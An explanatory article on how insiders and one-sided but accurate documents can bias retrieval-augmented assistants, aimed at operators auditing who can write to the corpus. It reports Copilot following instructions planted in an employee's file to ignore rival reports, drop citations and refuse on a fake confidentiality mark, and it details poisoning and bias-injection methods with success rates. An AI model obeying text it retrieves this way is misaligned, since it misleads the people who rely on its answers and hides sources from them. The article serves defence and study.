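# Insider-Uploaded and Accurate but One-Sided Documents as Threats to Retrieval-Augmented Assistants

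## How a retrieval-augmented assistant uses documents, and the two threats

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that answers each question using passages fetched from a document collection when the question is asked. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Organisations adopt it because a language model alone has no information about their contracts, incident reports or meeting notes. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists three advantages: the model can answer questions about private documents that were not in its training data, it stays current without retraining, and in principle it can cite the sources of its answers.

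The assistant searches a collection of documents called its corpus, and anyone who can write to the corpus has some influence over the answers. An insider, who has a legitimate right to add or edit documents, may add a misleading one. The documents may also be accurate but show only one side of a question. Ordinary safeguards handle both threats poorly because of how the assistant selects text to give the model.

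Suppose a company has an assistant that searches 20,000 documents. About 3,000 employees can upload documents, and together they add 10,000 a year. For each question, the assistant gives the model five passages. With a supply contract coming up for renewal, a purchasing manager asks the assistant whether the company should renew with supplier A or move to supplier B.

### From the question to the answer

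Before the manager types anything, software cuts every document into passages. An encoder, which is a neural network separate from the language model, turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a point in a space where texts about similar things lie close together. A database stores these lists, called vectors, each with a pointer back to its passage.

The question goes through the same encoder or a compatible one, and the retriever, the component that does the searching, compares its vector with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, define for a question q and a passage d as

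similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / ( ‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖ )

where E(q) and E(d) are the two embeddings. In words: multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. With two numbers per text instead of hundreds, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) gets 15/25, or 0.6, and ranks lower.

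The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the "top-k". Five is a common choice, and Wu and Saxena give practical reasons for it: more passages slow the model down, add irrelevant material and may exceed the model's input limit. The assistant puts the five passages in a prompt with the question and a standing instruction to answer from the material supplied. The model then writes its answer, and many products add links to the source documents. For the purchasing manager's question, the model receives five passages from a collection of 20,000 documents, and the company's other information about its suppliers plays no part in the answer.

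Similarity measures relevance. The formula uses only two embeddings, so the score doesn't reflect the author's standing, the document's date or any approval unless the operator adds a separate step for them. It doesn't reflect truth either. As Mohanty and colleagues point out, the retriever will return any text that is close to the question, true or not. The score also doesn't account for balance, because the formula scores each passage separately. If five passages in favour of supplier B are each slightly closer to the question than anything in favour of supplier A, a retriever that returns five passages will return only those.

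*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) measured how little a passage's embedding changes when its numbers are made false. The study altered the numbers in 12 passages written in the style of US government guidance on tax and benefits, then compared the embeddings before and after across 174 such pairs. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the old and new passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. The encoders average over all the word-pieces in a passage and treat a number like any other word. Because the number makes up only a few of those word-pieces, a large change in the amount need not move the average any further than a small one. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.9998 lie about one degree apart, so their scores against any question can differ by at most about 0.02, and a question that retrieves the correct passage will usually retrieve the false one as well. This is a single-author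 preprint that tested two encoders and a dozen passages, so the exact figures will not carry over to every system, though the averaging argument is more general.

### What PoisonedRAG showed

Poisoning in machine learning used to mean tampering with training data so that the model learned something wrong. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes this from corpus poisoning, which can change answers without retraining the model that writes them. An attacker can edit a shared folder much more easily than they can gain access to a developer's training run.

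*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) made this kind of attack widely known. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then inserts five texts meant to produce that answer. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model and, in the harder version of the test, knows nothing about the retriever. Each text must be similar enough to the question to rank among the top five retrieved, and must then lead the model to the chosen answer.

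With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, that more demanding version succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in three public corpora of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. Success rates across all eight models in the study ranged from 88 to 99%. Each corpus had 100 target questions, and an answer counted as a success if it contained the attacker's chosen reply. Because such string matching can be inaccurate, the researchers also checked answers by hand and got similar rates.

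Both conditions matter, though not equally for a company. When Zou and colleagues inserted texts that matched the question but made no false claim, they got the wrong answer 2 to 6% of the time. False texts on the right subject, with no extra step to attract the retriever, succeeded on 57%, 69% and 100% of questions, depending on the corpus. An employee who writes a false memo about supplier A is doing roughly the same thing, which takes no technical skill.

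Five texts can prevail among millions because an inserted text competes only with the handful of passages that lie near the same question. In the smallest of the three corpora, poisoned texts filled 96% of the places in the top five. When the researchers retrieved 50 texts instead of five, so that poisoned texts made up at most a tenth of what the model received, the attack's success rate on one corpus fell to 41%, which is still unsafe. For the example company, five poisoned documents would be 0.025% of the corpus, but the danger depends far more on their share of the five retrieved passages.

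On 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen, the inserted texts were retrieved for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. So an operator who tests the assistant on general questions could well see normal results while the one answer about the supplier contract is wrong.

The models in that study are now old. Mohanty and colleagues reran the original poisoned texts on the full 2.7-million-text corpus with a different retriever and newer models from three vendors. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. They attribute the drop from the original result to the change of retriever and models. Attacks have also become easier to mount. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents one that needs only a single poisoned text per question.

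A larger gap is that all the target questions had short factual answers, such as the name of a chief executive, because Zou and colleagues wanted answers they could score. They mention the possibility of an insider poisoning a company's private collection, and of answers that favour one brand over another, but they tested neither. To answer a question such as "Should we renew with A or move to B?", an assistant has to weigh evidence rather than look up a fact, and an attacker can bias that weighing without stating anything false.

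### A trusted source and true content

Someone deciding whether to admit a document tends to ask whether its source is trusted and whether its content is true. The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations. As an example, suppose supplier A delivered 4% of last year's orders late, supplier B quotes a lower price, and B's trial batch had more defects than A's usual deliveries.

| | Every statement is true | Something in it is false |
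|---|---|---|
| **Trusted source** | An employee's memo gives A's late orders and B's lower price and leaves out the defects. It passes both tests. So does an honest, balanced report. | An employee's memo puts A's late orders at 40%. It passes the source test and fails the truth test. |
| **Untrusted source** | Supplier B's own brochure, accurate and flattering, finds its way into the corpus. It passes the truth test and fails the source test. | An outsider plants a fabricated report about A. It fails both tests. |

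Most work on poisoning began in the bottom right-hand corner, with outsiders who plant falsehoods on pages that anyone can edit. A private collection keeps these outsiders out, but not insiders who might upload harmful documents. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual fixed corpus as one whose sources are known in advance and where few people have write access. At the example company, the sources are known, but 3,000 people have write access. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) remark in *ConfusedPilot* that, in businesses that run such assistants, "not all the employees can be trusted".

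Patil gives a short proof that a stricter check on a document's source does not stop an insider from uploading false content. Suppose a system admits any document with a valid digital signature and never examines what the document claims. An insider who holds a signing key can change a figure and sign the altered version, and the system will accept it. Against that insider, the signature check gives no more protection than having no check. Signatures still stop outsiders and identify who signed each file, but they do not verify the content.

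Accurate one-sided documents can pass a fact-check because they mislead by omission. Wu and Saxena define them as passages that are factually correct but consistently stress one side of an issue on which several views exist. To be useful to an attacker, such a passage must rank high for the question, lean clearly one way, and carry no obvious mark such as a false statement, an insult or an embedded command. In the illustration, anyone who checks the first memo against the purchasing records will find every line correct. The memo leaves out the defects in B's trial batch, and a reader can discover this only by comparing it with the rest of the evidence.

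The attacker in that work is an outsider who adds passages to loosely controlled sources such as the open web, and the attack substantially shifted answers to open-ended questions. Applying this result to an insider goes beyond the experiment, but it is not a large extrapolation, because the similarity score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage and an employee with upload rights can add a document more easily than a stranger can. The insider's document belongs in the top left corner of the table, where it passes both tests along with thousands of honest reports.

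A manager who sincerely prefers supplier B might write the same memo, word for word, and think of it as making a case. The term "poisoned document" is best kept for documents that someone added or edited to change the assistant's answers, so this memo would not be one. It would still have the same effect on the five passages. Companies depend on this kind of advocacy, and an operator who barred every one-sided document would lose much of the corpus.

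### Hidden instructions are a separate problem

Prompt injection is the better-known threat. In a document corpus, it works by placing an instruction inside a document, which the model then follows as if the operator had written it. This is possible because the prompt combines retrieved passages and the operator's instructions in one stretch of text. According to *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a study of assistants that advise engineers on computer failures, a language model cannot tell data from instructions within its prompt.

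In August 2026, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications. Prompt injection held the top spot for the third year in a row despite fairly few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for misinformation, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports.

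The separation is sensible. An injected instruction is a command to the model, while the poisoned memo about late orders contains a false claim and the one-sided memo contains only true ones. A filter that looks for commands can therefore detect only the injected instruction. An attacker can also combine these methods by taking a false or accurate document and adding an instruction to disregard competing passages.

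The boundary is sometimes unclear. *TriFleetRCA* considers an attacker who edits the wiki that supplies a company's runbooks, the written procedures for fixing faults. A runbook that names the wrong repair is a false statement, but the model may pass it on as a recommendation, and an engineer may carry it out. A false sentence in the purchasing handbook saying that company policy favours supplier B would work in much the same way. Because the sentence contains no command to the model, a filter built to catch commands would be unlikely to stop it.

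## Listing who can add documents and what they could change

An operator can start assessing an assistant's exposure by listing its write paths, the routes by which text gets into the corpus. There are usually several besides the upload folder. For example, Microsoft's documentation says that the search index for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, covers Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, web pages, OneNote notebooks and anything that connectors bring in from other systems. Copilot's answers can also draw on the mailbox of the person asking, so anyone who has the purchasing manager's email address can put text within reach of the manager's assistant, unless the company blocks it.

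Shared drives need separate entries for adding and editing files. On SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, the index takes in new files from shared sites once a day but immediately picks up changes to files it already holds. An employee's edit to one line of last year's supplier review may therefore reach the assistant sooner than a newly uploaded memo, and the edited file keeps its familiar title and location.

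A wiki page may have dozens of editors and no clear author. Employees often paste text from customers or suppliers into support tickets, so the name on a ticket doesn't reliably identify the source of its claims.

A synchronised connector copies material on a schedule from another system, such as a supplier portal or a sales database. The users of that system can therefore add or change the assistant's documents, and the assistant's operator may never have seen a list of them. If a supplier corrected a wrong figure in its portal, the assistant could go on using the old one for a week or more. In guidance for a preview feature, Microsoft says that it learns of changes from connectors built by customers or partners only when those connectors report them. For its own connectors, Microsoft relies on the schedule that the customer's administrator sets, and it advises an interval of under 14 days.

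The last entries are documents the assistant helps write, such as meeting summaries, draft reports and answers. When an employee saves one to a shared folder, it goes back into the corpus under that employee's name.

Beside each path, the operator should write down who can put text in and who acts on the answers. The operator can't get this comparison from ordinary access rules. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Copilot searches only what the person asking has permission to read. This limits what an answer can leak but not who can influence a recommendation, because authors can widen a document's reach by sharing it. A text file on a searchable site that everyone can open goes into the organisation-wide index, whereas sharing a file through a link that works for everyone adds it only to the indexes of people who follow the link.

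Computer scientists call this weakness the confused deputy problem, in which a person tricks a program into doing something that the program has the authority to do but the person does not. ConfusedPilot, the 2024 study by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, takes its name from this problem. In the illustration, a warehouse clerk has no authority over the supply contract, but can save a file that the assistant may select from 20,000 when the purchasing manager asks about the contract.

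Upload counts won't show which of the 3,000 employees to worry about. Ten thousand uploads a year averages between three and four per employee, so someone who added five memos about supplier B in a year, enough to fill all five places, would be only slightly above average.

### Who may be behind a document

A malicious employee wants to change a decision and knows that the document is misleading. ConfusedPilot (RoyChowdhury et al.) describes this kind of attacker. It lists aims that involve false information, partial information cherry-picked to suit a story, and confidential material that the victim has no right to see. A record of who uploaded each document may deter such an employee, since an investigator could use it to identify them.

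If an outsider uploads a document with an employee's stolen password, the same record shows the employee's name, and the inquiry begins with the wrong suspect. Symmetry Systems, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, published an article about the work in November 2024. According to the article, any identity that can save to an indexed location is enough, whether the document arrives through sabotage or because somebody deceived an employee. The article also recommends data-security software, so its author had a reason to stress the danger, but this point follows from how the assistant works. The operator therefore has to count accounts as well as people, including the accounts of contractors and automated services and any that former staff have left behind.

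An employee with an undeclared interest is harder to detect. Suppose supplier B has promised a purchasing analyst a job. The analyst writes the one-sided memo from the illustration under their own name and uploads it from their own account. The promised job, which a reader would most want to know about, appears in neither the memo nor its upload record.

An employee might write the same memo sincerely after a bad year of chasing late deliveries from A, and nobody should discipline them for it.

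Measures aimed at people therefore address only some of these threats. Upload records may deter a saboteur, and stronger sign-in protects an account. A duty to declare interests at least means that an analyst who hides one is breaking a rule. None of these measures helps with the advocate's memo. For that, the company needs evidence from the other side.

### A false sales report in Copilot

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested the malicious-employee scenario on a commercial product, Copilot for Microsoft 365, with documents stored in SharePoint. Microsoft has since changed the product, so the results describe only how it behaved at the time.

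The researchers invented a company with three employees. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a quarterly report on fleece jackets. She reports revenue of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million in three areas, all up from the previous quarter. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, uploads a report with a similar title. She gives figures of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million, all down, and writes that the company is closing its sales operations in the region. Bob, the executive sales director, then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

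The attack failed. Copilot presented both reports, one showing falling sales and the other rising sales, and named and linked to the author and source of each. Bob had good reason to suspect that one report was false, and he knew whom to ask. The researchers concluded that a document with false information was not enough by itself. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, however, plain false texts often succeeded, probably because those experiments planted five false texts for five retrieval slots, while Eve planted only one report, which left room for Alice's.

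Eve's report did work once she added instructions for Copilot, making it a prompt injection. In one version, she told Copilot to rely on her report alone, so Bob saw only the falling sales, with a link to Eve's file. In another, she also told Copilot to leave out the citation, so Bob had no author to check. In a third, she marked the contents as confidential, and Copilot declined to answer the question at all, although Alice's report carried no such mark.

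The changes took effect within minutes. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one malicious document, the version that suppressed other reports altered the answer after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 malicious documents, it took 406 seconds. The study includes transcripts that show what can happen but gives no success rates, so an operator can't estimate how often it would happen. The transcripts also contain slips, such as an answer credited to Eve's report that combines her downward percentages with Alice's revenue figures.

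Eve could also delete her report and still affect the answer for a short time. Copilot searched an index that it refreshed at intervals, not the live files, so it kept using the deleted report and gave Bob a link that no longer opened. The effect lasted about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted a malicious document, and about 74 seconds after they removed only the false passage. Genuine material remained available longer, up to about 183 seconds. If a corpus updates more slowly, for example through a connector that refreshes it every two weeks, a deleted claim could remain for days unless the operator also clears caches and copies.

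The false report in the deletion example contains no instruction, yet the printed answer gives only the false version. The paper doesn't explain why Alice's report was missing this time, even though Copilot had shown it in the failed attack.

False content can also outlast its source by being copied into new documents. If Bob saves Copilot's answer in a planning document, the wrong figures also appear under his name, and Copilot may retrieve them for the next person who asks. An investigator who deleted Eve's report would still have to find Bob's document. Eve can also delete the report herself once the copy exists. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report combining two of their attacks in this way, though they did not measure how far such copies would spread in a working company.

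### When a conflict becomes visible

The failed attack is encouraging, but Alice protected Bob at least as much as Copilot did. An assistant can show a conflict only if another document contradicts the new one and the retriever gives the model passages from both.

Often, no other document contradicts a false one. If only one analyst has visited supplier B's factory, the company has no second report of the visit to check a false one against. Even when a contradicting document exists, the system may not retrieve it. Alice's and Eve's reports had similar titles and covered the same figures, so a question that matched one was likely to match the other. But if Eve had uploaded five reports instead of one, they might have kept Alice's from being retrieved.

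The one-sided memo escapes detection for a different reason. Its statements about A's late orders and B's price are true, and so is the quality report on the defects in B's trial batch. A model that receives both documents therefore has no contradiction to point out and can only weigh the late orders and the price against the defects.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues include cherry-picked information among the attacker's aims, but the misleading reports in their worked examples all contain false figures. Their failed attack is therefore not evidence that Copilot would have exposed a selective but true memo. It does suggest that, beside each write path, an operator should also record who else writes about the same subject and whether their documents would contradict a false one.

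### What Microsoft has changed since 2024

According to the Symmetry Systems article, Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work at the security conference DEF CON. Several protections are now relevant to the attacks, though most deal with hidden instructions or outsiders.

Microsoft's security documentation describes classifiers that detect and block injected instructions, and a rule that a person must start or approve certain actions, such as sending an email. Microsoft has also extended Defender, its security-monitoring product, to raise an alert when a SharePoint file contains an injected instruction to Copilot. These measures apply to the versions of Eve's report that contained commands, but not to her plain false report or the one-sided memo. Microsoft cautions that Copilot's answers "might not always be accurate" and tells users to check them.

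*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a rule that administrators can also use to stop Copilot from drawing on email from outside the organisation. The rule was in public preview in July 2026, and Microsoft plans its general release for late January 2027. It applies to messages already in the mailbox as well as new ones, so a user may suddenly get a different answer to the same question. The rule goes by the sender's domain, so a message from a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 system counts as external, while a colleague's message counts as a trusted internal source. The article concedes that internal email can mislead too, but sets the problem aside by assuming that colleagues are always accurate, which an operator worried about insiders can't do.

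The change most relevant to insiders is a feature called authoritative sites. Copilot previously had no way to prefer one site's copy of a file over another's, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026). An administrator can now mark a SharePoint site as trusted, which puts its contents at the top of search results with a label showing that they come from the organisation. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *SharePoint* (2026), lists the preview for May 2026 and general availability for June. Microsoft allows up to 100 such sites per organisation. The mark applies to a whole site and can take up to 72 hours to take effect.

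If Alice's report had been on a marked site and Eve's somewhere else, Copilot would probably have favoured Alice's. But marking a site also gives more influence to everyone who can edit it. If a company marks a purchasing site with 400 editors, documents from any of the 400 have a better chance of reaching the top of the results. Marking can also make the results more one-sided. If the official purchasing site contains only the case for supplier B, marking it will push the evidence for supplier A further down.

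### Documented cases of inside influence

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reprinted, someone made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions in Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that its existing review process for such changes "was circumvented" (also quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

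xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say who was responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. A reply from Grok to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who changed its prompt.

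A prompt belongs on the list of write paths even though it isn't a document in the corpus, because one edit to it can affect every answer. The incident came to light because users noticed replies that had nothing to do with their questions. An operator can't count on that, because a slight preference for supplier B in an answer about suppliers would look normal.

A case from American medicine is closer to the employee with an undeclared interest. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that stored patients' records and showed doctors alerts with treatment advice. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer in return for using the software to influence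 prescriptions. It had asked for nearly $1 million for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department financed the payment and helped design the alert.

In its civil claims, the government also alleged that drug companies had helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when a doctor would see one and sometimes drafted the wording. The civil settlement covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. Practice Fusion did not admit these wider claims, and no court ruled on them. The Justice Department says that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but does not say how many they would have written anyway.

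The guidelines an alert rests on might each be genuine, but someone still selected them. A doctor who checked the alert against them could find that it matched without learning who had chosen them. The department adds that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, so some would also have failed a check of their content. To address the hidden interest, the settlement requires an independent body to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it.

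Suppliers have also tried to influence AI assistants from outside. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind links that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in later conversations. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services. Microsoft counted attempts, and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Supplier B would have the same motive, although these companies targeted the assistant's memory and not its documents.

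The Grok incident, the Practice Fusion case and the links that Microsoft found show that people with inside access, and companies with something to sell, do interfere with systems that give advice. None of them involved a poisoned document corpus, so they can't show how often anyone interferes by adding documents.

### A write-path table for the example company

The table applies the list to a choice between renewing with supplier A and moving to supplier B. Every entry is illustrative.

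| Write path | Who can write | Who relies on it | What a writer could change | What might contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New files on shared drives | 3,000 employees | Purchasing manager | Add a memo for B that takes one of the five places | Another memo on the same facts, if anyone has written one |
| Edits to existing purchasing files | 200 employees | Purchasing manager, finance | Alter A's late-order rate in a report that readers already trust | Delivery records, if the assistant can search them |
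| Wiki, including the purchasing handbook | 3,000 employees | All staff | State that company policy favours B | The approved policy, if it is in the corpus |
| Support tickets | Employees, and suppliers whose emails staff paste in | Purchasing manager, warehouse | Add complaints about A's deliveries | Tickets about B, of which there are few |
| Supplier-portal connector | Staff at A and B | Purchasing manager | Supply an accurate, flattering brochure | The other supplier's brochure, or an inspection report |
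| Saved answers and summaries | Any employee who uses the assistant | Whoever asks next | Repeat an earlier one-sided answer as if it were new evidence | The documents that the first answer left out |
| Standing instructions and trusted-site settings | 6 administrators | All staff | Tilt every answer, or promote one site's documents | Probably nothing in the corpus |

The settings deserve attention first, even though the shared drives and the wiki have the most writers. Only six accounts can change the settings, so they are easy to protect, and a bad change would affect all staff without showing up in any document. The edit rights come next, because 200 people can alter reports that the purchasing manager has no reason to question.

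The tickets could bias the answer even without an attacker. Supplier A has had years of deliveries to collect complaints, while Supplier B has delivered one trial batch. An assistant that searches the tickets will find far more criticism of A, even if A is more reliable. Deleting or blocking tickets would only hide real problems.

Before the manager relies on the answer, someone should also check who wrote the documents about supplier B. If one analyst wrote most of them, the assistant's answer depends largely on that analyst's judgement, even if many other employees could have added documents.

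## Estimating how far accurate but one-sided documents can shift an answer

An analyst who has written most of the documents about supplier B can change the assistant's recommendation without writing anything false. The assistant retrieves five passages for each question, and each one written by the analyst displaces another, sometimes one that contains evidence for supplier A. The model then faithfully summarises the five passages, even if they leave out that evidence.

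An operator can work out the first two steps by counting, but the third depends on the model. Two research groups have measured the third step, though with questions about public controversies rather than suppliers.

### Counting the five places

Suppose eight of the company's 20,000 documents directly address whether to renew with A or move to B. Three favour A, three favour B and two favour neither. The analyst then adds five accurate memos that stress A's late deliveries and B's lower price. The table ranks the thirteen documents by similarity to the purchasing manager's question, using illustrative scores.

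| Document | Favours | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added memo 1 | B | 0.86 | – | 1 |
| Added memo 2 | B | 0.85 | – | 2 |
| Added memo 3 | B | 0.83 | – | 3 |
| Timetable for the contract decision | Neither | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Added memo 4 | B | 0.81 | – | 5 |
| A's delivery record | B | 0.80 | 2 | 6 |
| Defects in B's trial batch | A | 0.79 | 3 | 7 |
| Added memo 5 | B | 0.78 | – | 8 |
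| B's price quotation | B | 0.77 | 4 | 9 |
| Audit of A's quality | A | 0.76 | 5 | 10 |
| Summary of A's contract terms | Neither | 0.74 | 6 | 11 |
| Estimated cost of switching | A | 0.72 | 7 | 12 |
| References from B's customers | B | 0.70 | 8 | 13 |

Before the memos were added, the model received two documents for each side and a timetable. Now it receives four memos for B and the timetable. The report on B's defects is still in the corpus, and the model would receive it if the manager asked about defects, but the manager would have to know to ask about them.

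Three memos would have been enough to push out both documents in A's favour. The first pushes out A's quality audit, leaving three documents for B and one for A. The second replaces B's price quotation, so the balance stays the same. The third pushes out the defect report, leaving none for A.

The five memos make up 38% of the documents about the decision but 80% of the passages the assistant retrieves (four of five). Retrieving ten passages instead of five would bring back the defect report and the audit, but seven documents would favour B and only two would favour A.

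Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, did a similar count on two public collections of scientific and medical texts. For each question they added five documents that repeated its wording, which came to 0.10% of one collection and 0.14% of the other. In the scientific collection, a retriever that combined keyword and semantic search ranked all five in its top ten for practically every question. The share of questions with at least one relevant honest document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. It would probably have fallen further if the retriever had returned only five documents.

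Few employees would copy the manager's question into a memo, but a few shared words may be enough for the assistant to retrieve it. On 162 of the longer questions, Sung and colleagues used only four of each question's main words, picked at random, and at least one added document still reached the top ten about 90% of the time. A memo about renewing with supplier A could easily share four words with the manager's question by chance. The researchers didn't generate answers, so their results cover only the first two steps.

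### A score for how far a passage leans

To measure the third step, researchers need a number for how far a text leans to one side. Wu and Saxena calculate this number from embeddings and call it the polarization score.

They start with several passages that answer the same question from different points of view. The passages share a topic, so the researchers assume that the largest remaining difference between their embeddings reflects the side each one takes. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most. The polarization score of a passage d is its position along that direction:

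PS(d) = u · E(d)

where E(d) is the passage's embedding and u is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of greatest variation. The shift between a passage and some reference text is the distance between their scores:

shift = | PS(d) − PS(reference) |

For example, with two numbers per passage, suppose four passages about the supplier contract lie at (0.9, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3), (0.9, −0.3) and (0.9, −0.4). They differ only in the second number, so u is (0, 1) and each passage's score is its second number. The first two passages lean one way and the last two lean the other. The calculation doesn't show which side is which, so someone has to read a passage from each end.

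To check the score, Wu and Saxena had another model, GPT-5.2, rate passages on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. The rankings produced by the score and by GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.896, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The sample size is unclear because the paper describes the sample as 50 passages in one place and as passages from 50 questions in another. The check relies on a model's judgement, with no human judgement beyond the researchers' own impressions.

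A company would need to repeat this check before using the score on its own documents. Principal component analysis finds the largest difference between passages, which among documents about two suppliers might be the difference between contracts and emails rather than between opinions. Even if it did separate opinions, a single axis would have to cover price, delivery and quality, and a passage can favour supplier A on price and supplier B on quality. Wu and Saxena acknowledge that real debates can have several axes and leave the extension to future work.

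### Adding one, five or ten passages

The researchers who designed the Epistemic Bias Injection attack tested it on 452 open-ended questions with a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, about ten per question. A language model told to stay factual wrote ten passages for each of two opposing sides of every question. An automated fact-checker found the passages' checkable claims at least as well supported as those in the Wikipedia pages. The researchers then added one, five or ten passages from one side at a time. They call the two directions negative and positive only to tell the opposing sides apart.

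When one negative passage was added, it filled 19% of the top five places on average. A single passage can fill at most 20%, so the retriever must have selected it almost every time. Five added passages filled 93% of the places, and ten filled 98%. Recall of relevant honest passages fell from 0.64 without an attack to 0.54 with one added passage, 0.06 with five and 0.01 with ten. Adding positive passages instead gave almost identical figures.

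These results came from passages that a model wrote for each question. Even so, only about three quarters of the passages both ranked above the honest pages and favored their side more strongly than any honest page did. The attack worked even though the rest failed to do both.

The next table shows how far the attack moved three models' answers. Each figure is the shift as a percentage of the average distance from zero of that model's answers before the attack.

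| Model | Negative, 1 added | Negative, 5 | Negative, 10 | Positive, 1 added | Positive, 5 | Positive, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 132% | 140% | 100% | 179% | 178% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67% | 125% | 132% | 92% | 203% | 203% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 115% | 122% | 36% | 185% | 201% |

For GPT-4.1, the average distance before the attack was 0.067, so a shift of 122% is about 0.08 on the polarization axis. The percentage doesn't measure how many answers changed or how much more biased readers would find them. Wu and Saxena say they don't know how large a shift must be to change a reader's mind.

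The largest of the three models, GPT-4.1, shifted less than the other two when one passage was added. With five added passages, it shifted about as much as they did, probably because almost no honest evidence was left for it to use.

The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the documents' bias passed into the answers. With five negative passages added, the text given to the DeepSeek model moved by about 0.11 on the axis, and the model's answers moved by about 0.08. In the positive direction, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12. The answers therefore moved roughly two thirds to three quarters as far as the evidence. The prompt had told the model to think critically about the passages and form its own conclusion, so a general instruction like this isn't a reliable safeguard.

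More honest evidence seems to reduce the shift. In a collection of Reddit discussions, each question had ten added passages and about fifty honest ones, and the DeepSeek model's answers shifted by 38% and 31% in the two directions, compared with 132% and 203% on the Wikipedia questions. The two collections differ in other ways, so the amount of honest evidence may not explain the whole gap. In a third set, built from a collection of factual questions, some shifts exceeded 400%. The answers in that set started at an average of 0.013, so close to zero that even a small change was a large percentage.

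### How often answers changed sides

The polarization score measures how far a text moves, but a manager is more likely to care whether the recommendation changes. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They asked 210 questions, five on each of 42 controversies such as electronic voting and the sale of birth control without a prescription. They added two, four, five or seven one-sided documents per topic to a collection of about 52,000.

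Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents. After resolving disagreements, the researchers counted all 252 as supported by their sources and clearly one-sided. This is better evidence of accuracy than an automated fact-checker provides, but the sources were themselves arguments from a debate website.

The researchers express the size of the attack as a poisoning share. For each topic, this is

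share = n / (N + n)

where n is the number of documents added and N is the number already there that argue either side. Adding seven documents to 30 gives 7/37, or 18.9%. The rest of the collection doesn't count. The researchers then average the shares over all 42 topics, and 18.9% was also the average at their highest dose.

A separate model coded each answer as +1 if it supported the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed the proposal and 0 if it was neutral. The stance score is the average of these codes. Yang and colleagues left out refusals and answers that a content filter blocked, because counting them as neutral would have made the system look more balanced than it was.

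With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, no defence and an 18.9% share, the stance score was +0.373 when the added documents supported the proposal and −0.325 when they opposed it. Without added documents, it was +0.043.

A score of +0.373 means that, among the 209 usable answers, supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 78, up from 9 before the attack. An answer that switches from opposition to support changes this difference by two, so at least about 35 answers, or one in six, must have changed. The true number could be much higher, since many answers may have moved only from neutral to support. Because the score is an average, it can't show whether the answer to any particular question would change.

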